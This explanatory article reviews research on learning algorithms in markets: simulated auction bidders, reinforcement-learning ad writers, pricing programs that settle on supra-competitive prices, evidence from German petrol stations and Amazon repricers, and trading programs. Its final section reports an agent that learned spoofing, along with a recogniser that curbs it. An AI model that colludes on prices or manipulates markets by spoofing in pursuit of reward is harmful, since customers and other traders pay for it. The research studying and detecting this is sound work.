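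The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the losing bid in a second-price auction. If the programs met only once, standard theory would predict bids of 0.95 in both formats. Across 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, revenue at the end of a run averaged 0.95 in second-price auctions but only 0.24 in first-price ones.

To see why, suppose both programs have been bidding 0.30 and one tries a different bid. The table gives that program's average profit per auction while its rival stays at 0.30.

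| Its bid | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (tie) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

In the first-price auction, one program learns to outbid its rival by a single step, at 0.35. The rival loses every time and tries other bids until it also reaches 0.35, where each program earns 0.325, less than when both bid 0.30. The first program updates only its estimate for the bid it makes, so its estimate for 0.30 still reflects the higher earnings, and it eventually tries 0.30 again. If its rival does so at about the same time, both return to the lower bid. In the second-price auction, the winner pays the same whichever winning bid it makes, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid. The rival has to bid higher to catch up, and the bids climb to 0.95.

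Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations for why the programs bid lower in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. One was that second-price auctions might be easier to learn because the best bid doesn't depend on the rival's. But the programs also reached 0.95 when the price was mostly the losing bid and partly the winning one, and those auctions have no such best bid. Another was that random exploration might miss the profitable bids in first-price auctions, where there are fewer of them, but restricting exploration to neighbouring bids changed little. A third was that second-price bidders might never discover low bids. When the researchers started both programs at 0.40 and let them explore enough, the second-price pair climbed to 0.95 and the first-price pair stayed low. Adding an artificial pull towards lower bids reduced bids in second-price auctions too, which supports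 the researchers' own explanation.

The programs had no agreement to keep bids low, and without a memory they couldn't deliberately punish a rival for bidding more. They also fell well short of their most profitable outcome, in which both bid 0.05. A bid that low rarely wins while the other program is exploring at random, so its estimated value seldom becomes high.

Telling bidders what they would have needed to bid to win removed most of the effect. With this information, a program can calculate what every possible bid would have earned and update all its estimates at once. When the rival bids 0.35, the estimate for 0.30 falls because that bid would have lost, while the estimate for 0.40 rises. Bids climbed to around 0.90 when programs had this information. Google began giving it to buyers in 2019, when it moved its Ad Manager auctions from second-price to first-price. Banchio and Skrzypacz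 warn that the information could make things worse if programs remember past bids, because they might use it to take turns winning.

Later simulations suggest the result may not be general. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the low bids depend on the programs' initial estimates, which Banchio and Skrzypacz had set higher than any bid could earn so that the programs would try every bid. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), the auction format made almost no difference to revenue when bidders used simple Q-learning. Second-price auctions earned more when the bidders were contextual bandits, and first-price auctions earned more when they were pacing algorithms, which spread a budget over time. An auction house therefore can't choose the better format without knowing what software its bidders use. None of these studies measured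 bids in a real ad market.

### Adverts written to win clicks

Learning systems now also help to write adverts. Meta offers advertisers a language model that suggests variations on their text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes training a version called AdLlama on click data. The researchers collected past adverts that differed only in their text and marked the version with the higher click rate as better. A second model learned from these pairs to score text, and reinforcement learning then trained AdLlama to write text that scored well. The reward included a penalty for length because AdLlama tended to write too much.

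Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 on 34,849 US advertisers. The control group had a model that only imitated selected examples. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7 percent higher click rate, roughly 3.3 percent compared with 3.1 percent, though the data are compatible with a gain of about 1 to 13 percent. These advertisers also created 18.5 percent more variations, but not more adverts, so some of the gain may have come from the delivery system having more versions to choose from.

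Jiang and colleagues call clicks a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. They describe the gain as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but the experiment did not measure sales or the accuracy of the text. Advertisers had to approve each variation, which gave them a chance to reject misleading ones. AdLlama learned from a single batch of past data, so it could not try new wording on users and learn from their reactions.

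The training pairs may also be flawed because Facebook's delivery system decided who saw each version of an advert, even though both versions had the same picture and targeting. If it showed one version to people who click more, that version would have looked better written than it was.

TikTok's owner, ByteDance, tried to avoid this problem in a system that makes video adverts. In *AgenticGen*, Bu, Song and colleagues (2026) reserved some traffic for groups of 12 videos advertising the same product and showed them to users at random, bypassing the usual ranking. They trained a scoring model on a million pairs of videos from this traffic. It picked the video with more clicks about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

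Clickbait can attract clicks, so Bu and colleagues added a second score for quality, based on judgements by human annotators. The quality model agreed with the annotators on 69.5 percent of pairs but picked the video with more clicks only 53.3 percent of the time, so judged quality was a poor guide to clicks. Training on the click score alone produced videos that beat the earlier system's 61 percent of the time on predicted clicks and 52 percent on quality. With both scores combined, the figures were 61 and 56 percent. Adding the quality score therefore barely reduced predicted clicks, but these results come from the same two models that supplied the training scores.

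In live tests on TikTok, the system trained on both scores raised the click rate by 2.72 percent and the conversion rate by 2.63 percent compared with a version trained only on examples. The value of conversions to advertisers, weighted by their bids, rose by 9.61 percent. Unlike the AdLlama experiment, these tests show that conversions did not fall as clicks rose. They did not measure whether users saw more or less clickbait.

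## Keeping prices high without an agreement

The bidding programs that Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated kept their bids low without an agreement or memory. Sellers want high prices, and their pricing programs can settle on a supra-competitive price, meaning one above the level that competing sellers would reach in a single round. In the best-known demonstration, two Q-learning programs built by Calvano and colleagues learned to charge such prices by trial and error. Other researchers have replicated the result but disagree about why the prices stay high, and the explanation affects whether "collusion" is the right word.

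### Two sellers and fifteen prices

In every round, the two simulated sellers choose prices at the same time for similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. Their 15 options are evenly spaced between 1.43 and 1.97, and they remember only the previous round's prices. The share of customers who buy from seller 1 is:

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the prices, 2 is the quality of each product, and 0.25 reflects how different the products seem to customers. The final 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. Seller 1's profit is its margin times its share:

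Profit₁ = (p₁ − 1) × q₁

| Price both sellers charge | Share of customers each | Profit each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 0.471 | 0.223 |
| 1.775 | 0.416 | 0.322 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.365 | 0.337 |

Neither seller can earn more by changing only its own price when both charge 1.473, and their combined profit is highest when both charge 1.925. Between these prices, each seller has a reason to undercut the other. For example, if both charge 1.775 and one cuts to 1.60, its profit for that round rises from 0.322 to 0.353, while the other's falls to 0.227.

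Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment and found an average price near 1.775. They express such results on a collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price:

(1.775 − 1.473) ÷ (1.925 − 1.473) = 0.302 ÷ 0.452 = 0.67

Calvano and colleagues use the same kind of scale for profits instead of prices. On that scale, a price of 1.775 corresponds to about 87 percent, because profit barely changes as the price approaches the monopoly level. Their average was 85 percent, so the two studies' results are similar even though their headline numbers differ.

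The profit gain fell to 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four. When one seller entered and left the market at random, the gain fell below 60 percent and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases.

### The forced undercut

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs may have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested what happens when one program undercuts the other. Once a pair had settled, the researchers forced one program to charge, for a single round, the price that would earn it the most against its rival's current price, then let both programs follow their learned policies again.

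The rival cut its price too, from 1.78 to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. The program that had undercut it also charged a low price in that round, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. Because of this short price war, undercutting reduced the program's discounted profits by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, as members of a cartel might.

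Other results seemed to support this. Programs without a memory can't respond to a price cut, and their profits were barely above the competitive level. Programs that gave little weight to the future also competed harder. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain was only 16 percent, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available one. After a small forced price cut, both programs set even lower prices before recovering. Calvano and colleagues argue that programs drifting mechanically back to their usual prices would not first move further away from them.

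### Rival explanations

If learned punishment keeps prices high, each program has learned that undercutting leads to lower profits in later rounds. Its table then holds low values for lower prices, and those values are roughly right.

Correlated errors could also keep prices high without any punishment. The economists Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe it, two programs that learn together have correlated estimates of each price's profits, because what each earns depends on what both charged. If both happen to charge high prices in the same rounds, both raise their estimates for high prices. Each then overrates high prices, which do well only because its rival is charging them too.

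Prices may also stay high because the programs never try more profitable alternatives. Once random choices become rare, Q-learning stops updating its estimates for the prices it doesn't charge. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite a simulation by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which short-sighted programs also calculated what every other price would have earned. Prices then fell to the competitive level, much as bids rose in the auction simulations when programs learned what they would have needed to bid to win.

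These explanations make different predictions. If punishment keeps prices high, no deviation should be profitable, and a program should still punish undercutting when it meets a new rival. If prices are high because the programs have correlated errors or have stopped experimenting, there may be profitable deviations that neither has found, and the high prices may depend on which two programs are competing.

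### Tests on 1,024 trained pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested these predictions on 1,024 pairs of programs. They first switched off learning and random choices, so any reaction had to come from what the programs had already learned. The forced undercut produced the same pattern as before, but the results of the other tests are hard to explain as punishment.

| Test | If programs punish undercutting | Result |
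|---|---|---|
| One program undercuts for a round | Rival cuts its price | Rival cut in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs |
| One program raises its price for a round | Rival has little reason to cut | Rival cut in 960 of 1,024 pairs |
| Rival cooperates until undercut, then punishes forever | Program keeps its price high | 1,577 of 2,048 programs undercut within four rounds |
| New partner from another training run | Prices stay high | Collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134 |
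| Best possible deviation | Deviation loses money | Profit rose by 17.5 percent on average |

When one program raised its price to the monopoly level, the other usually cut its price to about 1.51, and both then returned to their old prices. Epivent and Lambin had already reported this reaction in the same simulated market. The second program had no obvious reason to punish the increase, since it gains customers when its rival charges more. The price cut could still be punishment, because in theory a cartel could treat any departure from the usual price as a breach, but Epivent and Lambin note that no documented human cartel has worked that way.

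The way the tables work offers a simpler explanation. With learning off, each combination of previous prices always leads to the same next combination. There are only 225 combinations, so prices must eventually repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every starting point led to the same final price or cycle, so prices would return there after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found the same in 92 percent of their runs and took it as a sign of robust cooperation.

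Training did make pairs return to their earlier prices more often and more quickly. Trained pairs returned 99 percent of the time and took 5 rounds on average, compared with 70 percent and 14 rounds for pairs with random tables. After a forced change in either direction, prices usually move down first, probably because the learned policies mostly set fairly competitive prices outside the few situations where a pair has settled. This also weakens the argument from small cuts, since a table can lower prices a long way before returning them to the usual level.

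The programs could have learned a real punishment rule, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two by hand in a table the same size as the programs' own. One rule charged the competitive price for exactly as long as its rival undercut it, then returned to the high price. The other charged the competitive price permanently once its rival had undercut it.

### New partners

The re-matching test checks whether programs that learned to keep prices high together can also do so with new partners. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs and let them play without further learning. The new pairings had an average index of 0.134, which corresponds to a price of about 1.53, and in 7.4 percent of the 2,000 pairings the average price was below the competitive level. Pairs of programs that had settled on the same price with their old partners did no better than other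 new pairs. Against nine hand-written opponents, some of which punished and some of which cooperated, the programs' average index was 0.155.

Calvano and colleagues had also paired their trained programs with new partners, but with learning switched on. The profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. A new partner therefore disrupts the high prices, but programs that are still learning can restore them.

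### The best deviation

A forced price cut lasting one round lost money in 92 percent of pairs, with an average gain of 0.035 in that round and a discounted loss of 0.208 afterwards. Because the rival's policy was frozen, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could also calculate the most profitable plan for exploiting it, taking into account its reaction to every price. This plan could keep deviating for as long as that was profitable, and it usually made money. At least one program had a profitable alternative in all but one of the 1,024 pairs.

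The researchers blame the lack of experimentation. As random choices become rare, a pair spends nearly all its time around one set of prices, and its estimates for other prices rest on a few old samples. More price options should make this worse, because the same amount of experimentation has to cover more prices. With 100 prices instead of 15 and the same training time, the index fell from 0.64 to 0.24, equivalent to a profit gain of roughly 37 percent. Calvano and colleagues still found a gain of 70 percent with 100 prices, but they trained each pair until its choices were stable, rather than for a fixed two million rounds.

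The two studies also differ on how much profit the programs miss. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their runs, neither program could do better against its rival, and that the average loss was 0.2 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this calculation covered only one-step changes from the settled prices and so missed longer plans. Yet the 2020 paper describes its benchmark as the best response to the rival's learned strategy, which seems to include longer plans. Differences in training may explain part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan fell from 17.5 to 10.4 percent, though five pairs are too few to settle the question.

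### Is it still collusion?

Economists usually mean more by collusion than high prices. Calvano and colleagues quote the economist Joseph Harrington's definition, which requires "a reward-punishment scheme designed to provide the incentives" to keep prices up. The forced undercut was the main evidence that pricing programs had learned such a scheme. If a program reacts the same way to a price rise, and a cleverer deviation would be profitable, that evidence is no longer enough. The distinction also matters legally, because competition law mostly targets agreements, and two programs that have merely stopped experimenting are even less like parties to an agreement than two that enforce a price.

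Customers pay the higher price either way. The apparent punishment could still discourage real competitors, because a manager who tried a brief price cut would probably lose money and might not try anything more elaborate.

The explanation also affects which remedies would work. If the high prices depend on the particular pair of programs rather than on either one alone, then a new entrant or a retrained competitor should disrupt them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso claim this only for programs that have stopped learning, because programs that are still learning can coordinate again over tens of thousands of rounds. Their tests cover one learning method, one demand formula and one discount factor, and all used the same 15 prices except in the comparison of different numbers of prices. Programs based on neural networks might learn real punishment rules.

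In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) simulated four power generators that learn what to bid, and proposed several tests for tacit collusion. They checked whether the other generators bid lower for a while after one starts to compete, whether high profits depend on memory and on valuing future profits, and whether competing raises a generator's profit at first but leaves it worse off once its rivals adapt. The results supported tacit collusion in some high-profit outcomes but not in others. In the pricing experiment, a forced price rise also produced much the same drop and recovery as the first test checks for, so that test would be more convincing alongside one in which a generator bids higher.

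### Programs that ignore their rivals

Many companies use much simpler methods than Q-learning. They fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, charge the price that would earn the most according to the curve, and repeat. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies sellers who do this without including their rivals' prices. These sellers can't punish each other, because they don't look at what the others charge.

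An invented example shows how prices can still rise. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells:

Sales = 12 − 2 × own price + rival's price

The competitive price is 4 and the monopoly price is 6. If the rival stays at 4 while a seller tries different prices, the seller's data follow this line:

Sales = 16 − 2 × own price, so the best price is 4

If the rival's price always happens to move with the seller's own, the data look different:

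Sales = 12 − own price, so the best price is 6

In the second case, the seller sees that it loses few customers when it raises its price. It doesn't know that this is because its rival raised its price too.

Baek and colleagues prove that prices can become correlated even if they start out independent. Suppose both sellers have a history of random prices that were mostly too low. Each seller raises its price based on its fitted curve, so both prices rise together. The new data then make customers seem more loyal than they are. In an idealised version with identical average starting prices, little initial variation and unlimited time, sellers who start below the competitive price end up at the monopoly price. Sellers who start between the competitive and monopoly prices stay where they are.

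With two sellers, more than a quarter of the possible pairs of average starting prices meet the conditions that guarantee prices above the competitive level. The effect also appeared in simulations based on the Greater Boston rental market, where it was strongest when landlords' starting prices were similar and either all too high or all too low.

Wu and Zeevi (2026) are more sceptical in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*. If sellers never stop making independent random changes to their prices, the misleading correlation fades and prices converge to the competitive level. If the random changes die away too quickly, prices can settle almost anywhere between the competitive and the collusive level. A seller who accounts for rivals' prices also earns more than one who ignores them, so every seller has a reason to switch, and prices are competitive once all of them do.

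The two papers are compatible, because Baek and colleagues assume that random pricing ends after an initial phase. Which result is more realistic depends on what companies do. Random price changes cost money, so companies have a reason to stop making them, and some sellers can't easily get their rivals' prices. But a company that compares its forecasts with its sales may well notice that something is missing from its demand curve.

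### Learning in a realistic time

Calvano and colleagues' algorithms typically needed 850,000 rounds, which would take 97 years at one price change per hour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a faster method called soft actor-critic in the same simulated market. It uses neural networks, so what it learns about one price also changes its estimates for similar prices. Prices above the competitive level emerged within 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly changes.

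The faster programs were less successful. Across 100 runs, the profit gain ranged from 10 to 60 percent and averaged about 30 percent, below the 40 percent that sellers would get by picking prices at random. A forced undercut was unprofitable in 36 percent of tests. That share had been 41 percent after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive, so the 36 percent figure is weak evidence that the programs learned to punish undercutting as prices rose. When undercutting was profitable, it usually gained very little. Frick's forced cuts lasted only one round, so it is unclear whether a longer cut would have earned more.

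Another method, proximal policy optimisation, reached profit gains above 80 percent in about 5,000 rounds, or seven months of hourly price changes. It did so by charging high prices whatever its rival did. A competitor could easily exploit such a program, but if every seller used one and none of them experimented, customers would still pay high prices.

Companies could save time by training their pricing programs in a simulation before using them. The re-matching results suggest that this would help less in pricing than in a game like chess, because much of what a pricing program learns is specific to the rival it trained with.

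### Petrol stations in Germany

Evidence from real markets that pricing software raises prices is much stronger than evidence of how it does so. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of language models that set prices, calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices "substantial". The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that researchers still dispute how large a threat self-learning algorithms pose.

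Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Germany publishes stations' prices, which gives researchers detailed data and also lets the software watch competitors closely. But nobody publishes a list of the stations that use it. According to a summary by two of the study's authors, Clark and Ershov (2023), which is also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the researchers looked for sudden changes in four kinds of behaviour:

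- the number of price changes per day
- the speed of response to competitors' price changes
- the response to changes in the price of crude oil
- the response to local weather

For each station and each kind of behaviour, they found the week with the clearest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, which fits the timing of the software's marketing.

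A station might buy software when its local market is changing, so comparing adopters with other stations could mislead. The researchers therefore predicted whether each station would adopt from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, which they treated as an indicator of support from the brand's headquarters. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent. The estimate is valid only if the brand's decision affected margins solely through the software. If a brand changed its general pricing policy at the same time, the method would wrongly attribute the effect of that change to the software.

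Adopting the software had a much larger effect on stations with local competitors than on those without. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 percent higher when all of them had adopted it than when none had. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that, in markets with two stations, margins rose if both adopted it but not if only one did. If the software simply predicted demand better, it should also have helped stations with no competitors, so these results suggest that it weakened competition.

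After every station in a market had adopted pricing software, a station was more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. This looks more like punishment for undercutting than the behaviour of the simulated programs, which also cut their prices after a rise. However, stations were identified as adopters partly by how quickly they responded, so the method itself accounts for some of the quicker reaction. An ordinary competitive business might also match a competitor's price cut.

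Frick notes that margins rose gradually over about two years, as they might if the software had to learn. But researchers don't know which algorithms the stations used or how many competing stations bought the same product. A shared supplier could coordinate prices in a way that independent programs can't. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software companies or petrol brands.

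Margins can also rise for reasons unrelated to software. Since April 2026, a German rule has allowed petrol stations to raise prices only at noon. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, an early study of the rule, estimates that petrol margins increased by 5 to 6 cents a litre around the time it took effect.

### Repricing on Amazon

Automated pricing has been common on Amazon for a decade. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of over 1,600 best-selling items, which found that more than a third of the sellers had automated their prices in 2015. Much of the pricing software follows written rules. A typical rule slightly undercuts the cheapest competitor, down to a minimum price the seller has set.

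*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* finds that sellers who started using automated pricing tools cut their prices by 16.93 percent, and that market prices fell by 9.67 percent. Automation was therefore good for customers at first. But sellers who keep undercutting each other soon reach their minimum prices, so software companies developed "resetting" rules, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage competitors to raise theirs.

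Suppose two sellers have undercut each other down to $10, and one has a rule to raise its price back to $15 when this happens. The other's rule is to charge one cent less than its competitor, so it goes up to $14.99. They then undercut each other again, and the average price over the cycle is well above $10. The second seller's software has helped raise prices by following an ordinary undercutting rule.

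In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, adopting a resetting rule eventually raised both competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4 percent. The study's model implies that the average price over a cycle would equal the monopoly price. But cycles were relatively rare in the data, even among products where at least one seller used a repricing tool.

People designed the resetting rules to avoid price wars, so these cycles are not an unexpected strategy that a program learned. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) points out that independent software companies that design such rules can benefit from steering sellers away from price wars, because profitable clients keep paying their subscriptions. In research by Brown and MacKay, cited in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, prices also rose for all sellers when some had faster pricing technology than others. A slow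 seller gains little from a price cut if a faster one can match it almost at once.

Coordination doesn't always hurt customers. Sellers on Amazon also pay for advertising, and *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) uses simulations and a large set of Amazon data to study learning programs that choose prices and advertising together. When searching for products takes customers a lot of time or effort, these programs can coordinate on prices below the competitive level.

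## Trading on the effect of one's own orders

A fund that wants to buy a million shares usually has to pay more for some of them, because too few are on offer at the current price. Other traders may also suspect that the buyer knows something good about the company and raise their prices before the fund has finished. A large trader's profit therefore depends partly on how its own orders change the price. A program that learns from its profits can learn to use this effect, by trading less than it otherwise would or by placing orders that mislead other traders. Researchers have observed both in simulated markets.

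### A market with two informed traders

Dou and colleagues adapted a model of trading that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. Each round has a new asset that expires when the round ends, much like an option in its final hours. The asset is worth 1 on average, but its value varies from round to round. Four kinds of participant trade it:

- Two informed traders know the value in advance and choose how much to buy or sell.
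- Noise traders place random orders, for instance because they need cash.
- Bargain hunters, which the study calls information-insensitive investors, buy when the price is below 1 and sell when it is above, whatever the news.
- A market maker sees the total of the informed and random orders, but not who placed them, and sets the price.

The market maker tries to limit both the amount it must itself buy or sell and the gap between price and value. If there are many bargain hunters, they absorb most orders, and the price depends mainly on how much the other traders want to buy. If there are few, the price is mostly the market maker's best guess at the value, given the orders it sees.

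In the study's main setting, which has many bargain hunters, each extra unit of buying raises the price by about 0.002. Suppose the asset turns out to be worth 2. Leaving out the noise, the model gives:

Price = 1 + 0.002 × total informed orders

Profit = (2 − price) × own order

| What the traders do | Orders | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 167 each | 1.67 | 55.6 each |
| Act as one | 125 each | 1.50 | 62.5 each |
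| One holds back, the other doesn't | 125 and 188 | 1.63 | 46.9 and 70.3 |

When the traders compete, neither can earn more by changing only its own order. If both bought less, both would earn more, but each could then earn still more by raising its own order. Even competing traders stop buying when the price reaches 1.67, although the asset is worth 2.

The study scores profits on a collusion index that runs from competing to acting as one. In this study, profits at the two ends differ by only 12.5 percent, so a high score can mean a modest gain.

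Dou and colleagues then replaced the informed traders with two Q-learning programs. Each program receives the current value and stores the previous round's price and value. With 31 price levels, ten possible values and 15 order sizes, its table has 46,500 cells. The programs start with no information about the market and can't communicate. For each setting, the researchers ran 1,000 simulations, each lasting until neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

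On average, the programs earned more than competing traders would at every level of noise. The gain was largest when noise was very low or very high, and the programs achieved it in two different ways.

### Restraint under threat

With almost no noise, the index averaged about 0.75, so profits were about 10 percent above the competitive level. To find out what kept the programs from trading more, the researchers added a surprise order that pushed the price further than usual, as if one of the programs had overtraded. On average, a surprise of 0.25 percent of a program's usual order had no effect. Surprises of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent all made both programs trade more aggressively in the next round, by similar amounts. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. Traders hold back until the price moves too far, then compete hard for a while, which lowers everyone's profits.

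In a second test, the researchers forced one program to overtrade for a single round. It earned more in that round at the other's expense, but in the next round both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. In a third test, the researchers hid the previous price from the programs, and the index fell to zero.

Dou and colleagues explain how trial and error can produce this pattern. At first, most choices are random and aggressive orders do best on average, so both programs come to favour them. As random choices become rare, both programs trade aggressively nearly all the time, prices move a long way and profits are low. If a program trades aggressively after a small price move, it returns to this low-profit situation. Its estimate of the profit from doing so keeps falling until it drops below its old estimate for cautious trading. Once both programs trade cautiously after small moves,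 they earn more and continue to trade this way. They still trade aggressively after large moves, which acts as the threat.

The evidence for punishment is incomplete because every surprise order in the main trading experiments pushed the price in the direction of overtrading. A push the other way would be a useful check, since simulated sellers in the pricing studies that cut their prices after a rival's cut also cut them after a rival's increase. The researchers report that no small change of strategy would have been profitable, but a more elaborate plan might have been. They also say that the strategies don't meet all the requirements of the theoretical equilibrium they resemble.

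The threat works only if traders can tell from prices that someone has overtraded, and random orders hide this. In the simulations, the programs relied mainly on the threat only while a typical random order was below about 3 units, or roughly 2 percent of an informed trader's order, which would be a remarkably quiet market. The threat also requires many bargain hunters. When there are few, the market maker studies the orders for information, and informed traders must hide their orders among the random ones to make any money, so traders again can't tell much from prices about what each of them did. Dou and colleagues prove that even fully rational traders couldn't sustain the threat when random orders are too large or bargain hunters too few.

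### Shared caution

When there was a lot of noise, the programs still earned more than traders who competed with each other would, but neither reacted when the other overtraded. The extra profit came from a learning error that made both too cautious.

A random order of 100 units moves the price by 0.2. This changes the profit on an informed order of 167 by about 33, but on an order of 125 by only 25, so larger orders have more variable profits. After a run of bad luck with large orders, a program's estimate of their profit drops and it stops placing them, so the estimate is never corrected. After a run of good luck, it keeps placing them and the estimate gradually returns to the right level, so only the errors that make large orders look bad persist. Dou and colleagues call the result "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of the threat.

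More noise makes this error worse and so raises profits, but it also weakens the threat. The threat depends on how much weight the programs give to future profits, which has little effect on shared caution. When there are few bargain hunters, shared caution appears at any level of noise.

The learning rate matters a great deal because a run of bad luck misleads a program less when the rate is low. The table shows each program's index in the noisy market at different learning rates.

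| Learning rates | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 for both | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 for both | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.001 for the first, 0.1 for the second | 1.2 | 0.1 |

A program earns more with the lower learning rate whatever rate its rival uses, but both earn less if both use the lower rate. This is a prisoner's dilemma between the firms that choose the software. One firm could therefore profit by switching to the lower rate, which could end the arrangement. In a further experiment, programs that learned their own learning rates tended to settle on high ones, so the researchers expect the arrangement to last. Real firms seem unlikely to behave the same way, since their engineers can test a better algorithm on past data instead of waiting for the program to find it.

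It is unclear whether more competitors would help. When there was little noise, the index fell as the number of programs increased from four to nine. The researchers report that the index rose instead when there was a lot of noise, although their theory predicts a fall.

### What it costs everyone else

When informed traders hold back, the price reflects less of their information. In the earlier example, competition moves the price to 1.67. If both programs hold back enough to reach an index of 0.75, the price reaches only about 1.58, which is about a quarter farther from the true value. Liquidity, defined in the model as how little each random order adds to the market maker's holdings, also falls.

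With little noise, each program earned about 54 per round on average and the bargain hunters lost about 108. By the model's formulas, competing traders would have earned about 49 each. Most of the bargain hunters' loss therefore comes from trading against better-informed traders, and about a tenth comes from the programs' restraint. In the noisy market, each program again earned about 54, while the bargain hunters lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20.

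### Is it collusion?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the study's central term, "collusion". The word implies a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing, which Brown thinks requires intent, but according to the study's abstract the programs have no "agreement, communication, or intent".

This is a fair point about ordinary language, but Dou and colleagues use a different definition, which they contrast with the legal emphasis on intent. They call an outcome collusive if traders together earn more than they would by competing, and each could make a short-term gain at the others' expense by deviating from it. The disagreement over the word doesn't affect the finding about profits.

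The title of Brown's article makes the larger claim that this is simply how markets work. Informed traders normally hold back to avoid revealing what they know, but the competitive benchmark already includes this restraint, and the index measures only what goes beyond it.

Brown's objection is much stronger against shared caution than against the threat, because only the threat resembles the reward-and-punishment scheme in Harrington's definition of collusion. Under the study's definition, two firms that happened to buy the same flawed software would count as colluding even if neither program ever responded to the other.

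It is unclear whether any of this could happen outside a simulation. Across all the experiments, the programs needed between 20 million and about 50 billion rounds to settle. Even if a new contract expired every second of the trading day, 20 million rounds would take more than three years and 50 billion more than 8,000. Discussing the work of Dou and colleagues at a workshop, Hao Yang of the Swiss Finance Institute asked whether traders really train programs for that long, and whether there would be enough data, given how much market conditions vary. Training in a simulator would save time but, as with pricing programs, might not prepare a program for its real rivals. Dou and colleagues describe the study as a qualitative proof of concept.

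### An agent that learned to spoof

Orders can also affect prices without leading to a trade, because other traders watch the orders waiting in the market. Spoofing exploits this. Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022) tested whether a trading program would discover spoofing without encouragement.

The simulated market had just over 1,000 traders, including ten fast traders that predicted prices from waiting orders. Byrd added a Q-learning agent whose reward was its trading profit minus a small penalty for each message to the exchange. A version that couldn't cancel orders learned to make a modest profit without spoofing, but a version with that ability learned to spoof and, in most settings, earned more than a spoofing program Byrd had written by hand.

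This fits the definition of an unexpected strategy, although Byrd had checked before training the agent that a hand-written spoofing policy could profit using the same observations and actions. The agent had only a handful of actions, so spoofing was much easier to find than it would be for a system with thousands.

To prevent it, Byrd used a recogniser, a neural network that gives any sequence of 20 orders and cancellations a score from 0 to 1 for how much it looks like spoofing. It had learned from simulated traders, some of which were deliberately spoofing. On more than half a million new sequences, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one case. One method of using the recogniser reduces the agent's reward:

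Adjusted reward = profit × (1 − recogniser's score)

A profit of $1,000 with a score of 0.9 therefore counts as $100. The other method checks each possible action before the agent chooses one, and lowers the probability of any action that would make the agent's recent history look like spoofing.

| Version of the agent | Recogniser's score | Agent's daily profit | Average daily loss of order-watching traders |
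|---|---|---|---|
| Can't cancel orders | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |
| Free to maximise profit | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Recogniser reduces reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| Recogniser checks actions | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

(The last column leaves out the fastest of the ten order-watching traders.)

With the recogniser, the agent kept about a third of its profit and its score fell by at least 90 percent. It also avoided rare but enormous losses. Byrd thinks the unrestricted agent suffered these when other traders accepted orders it meant to cancel.

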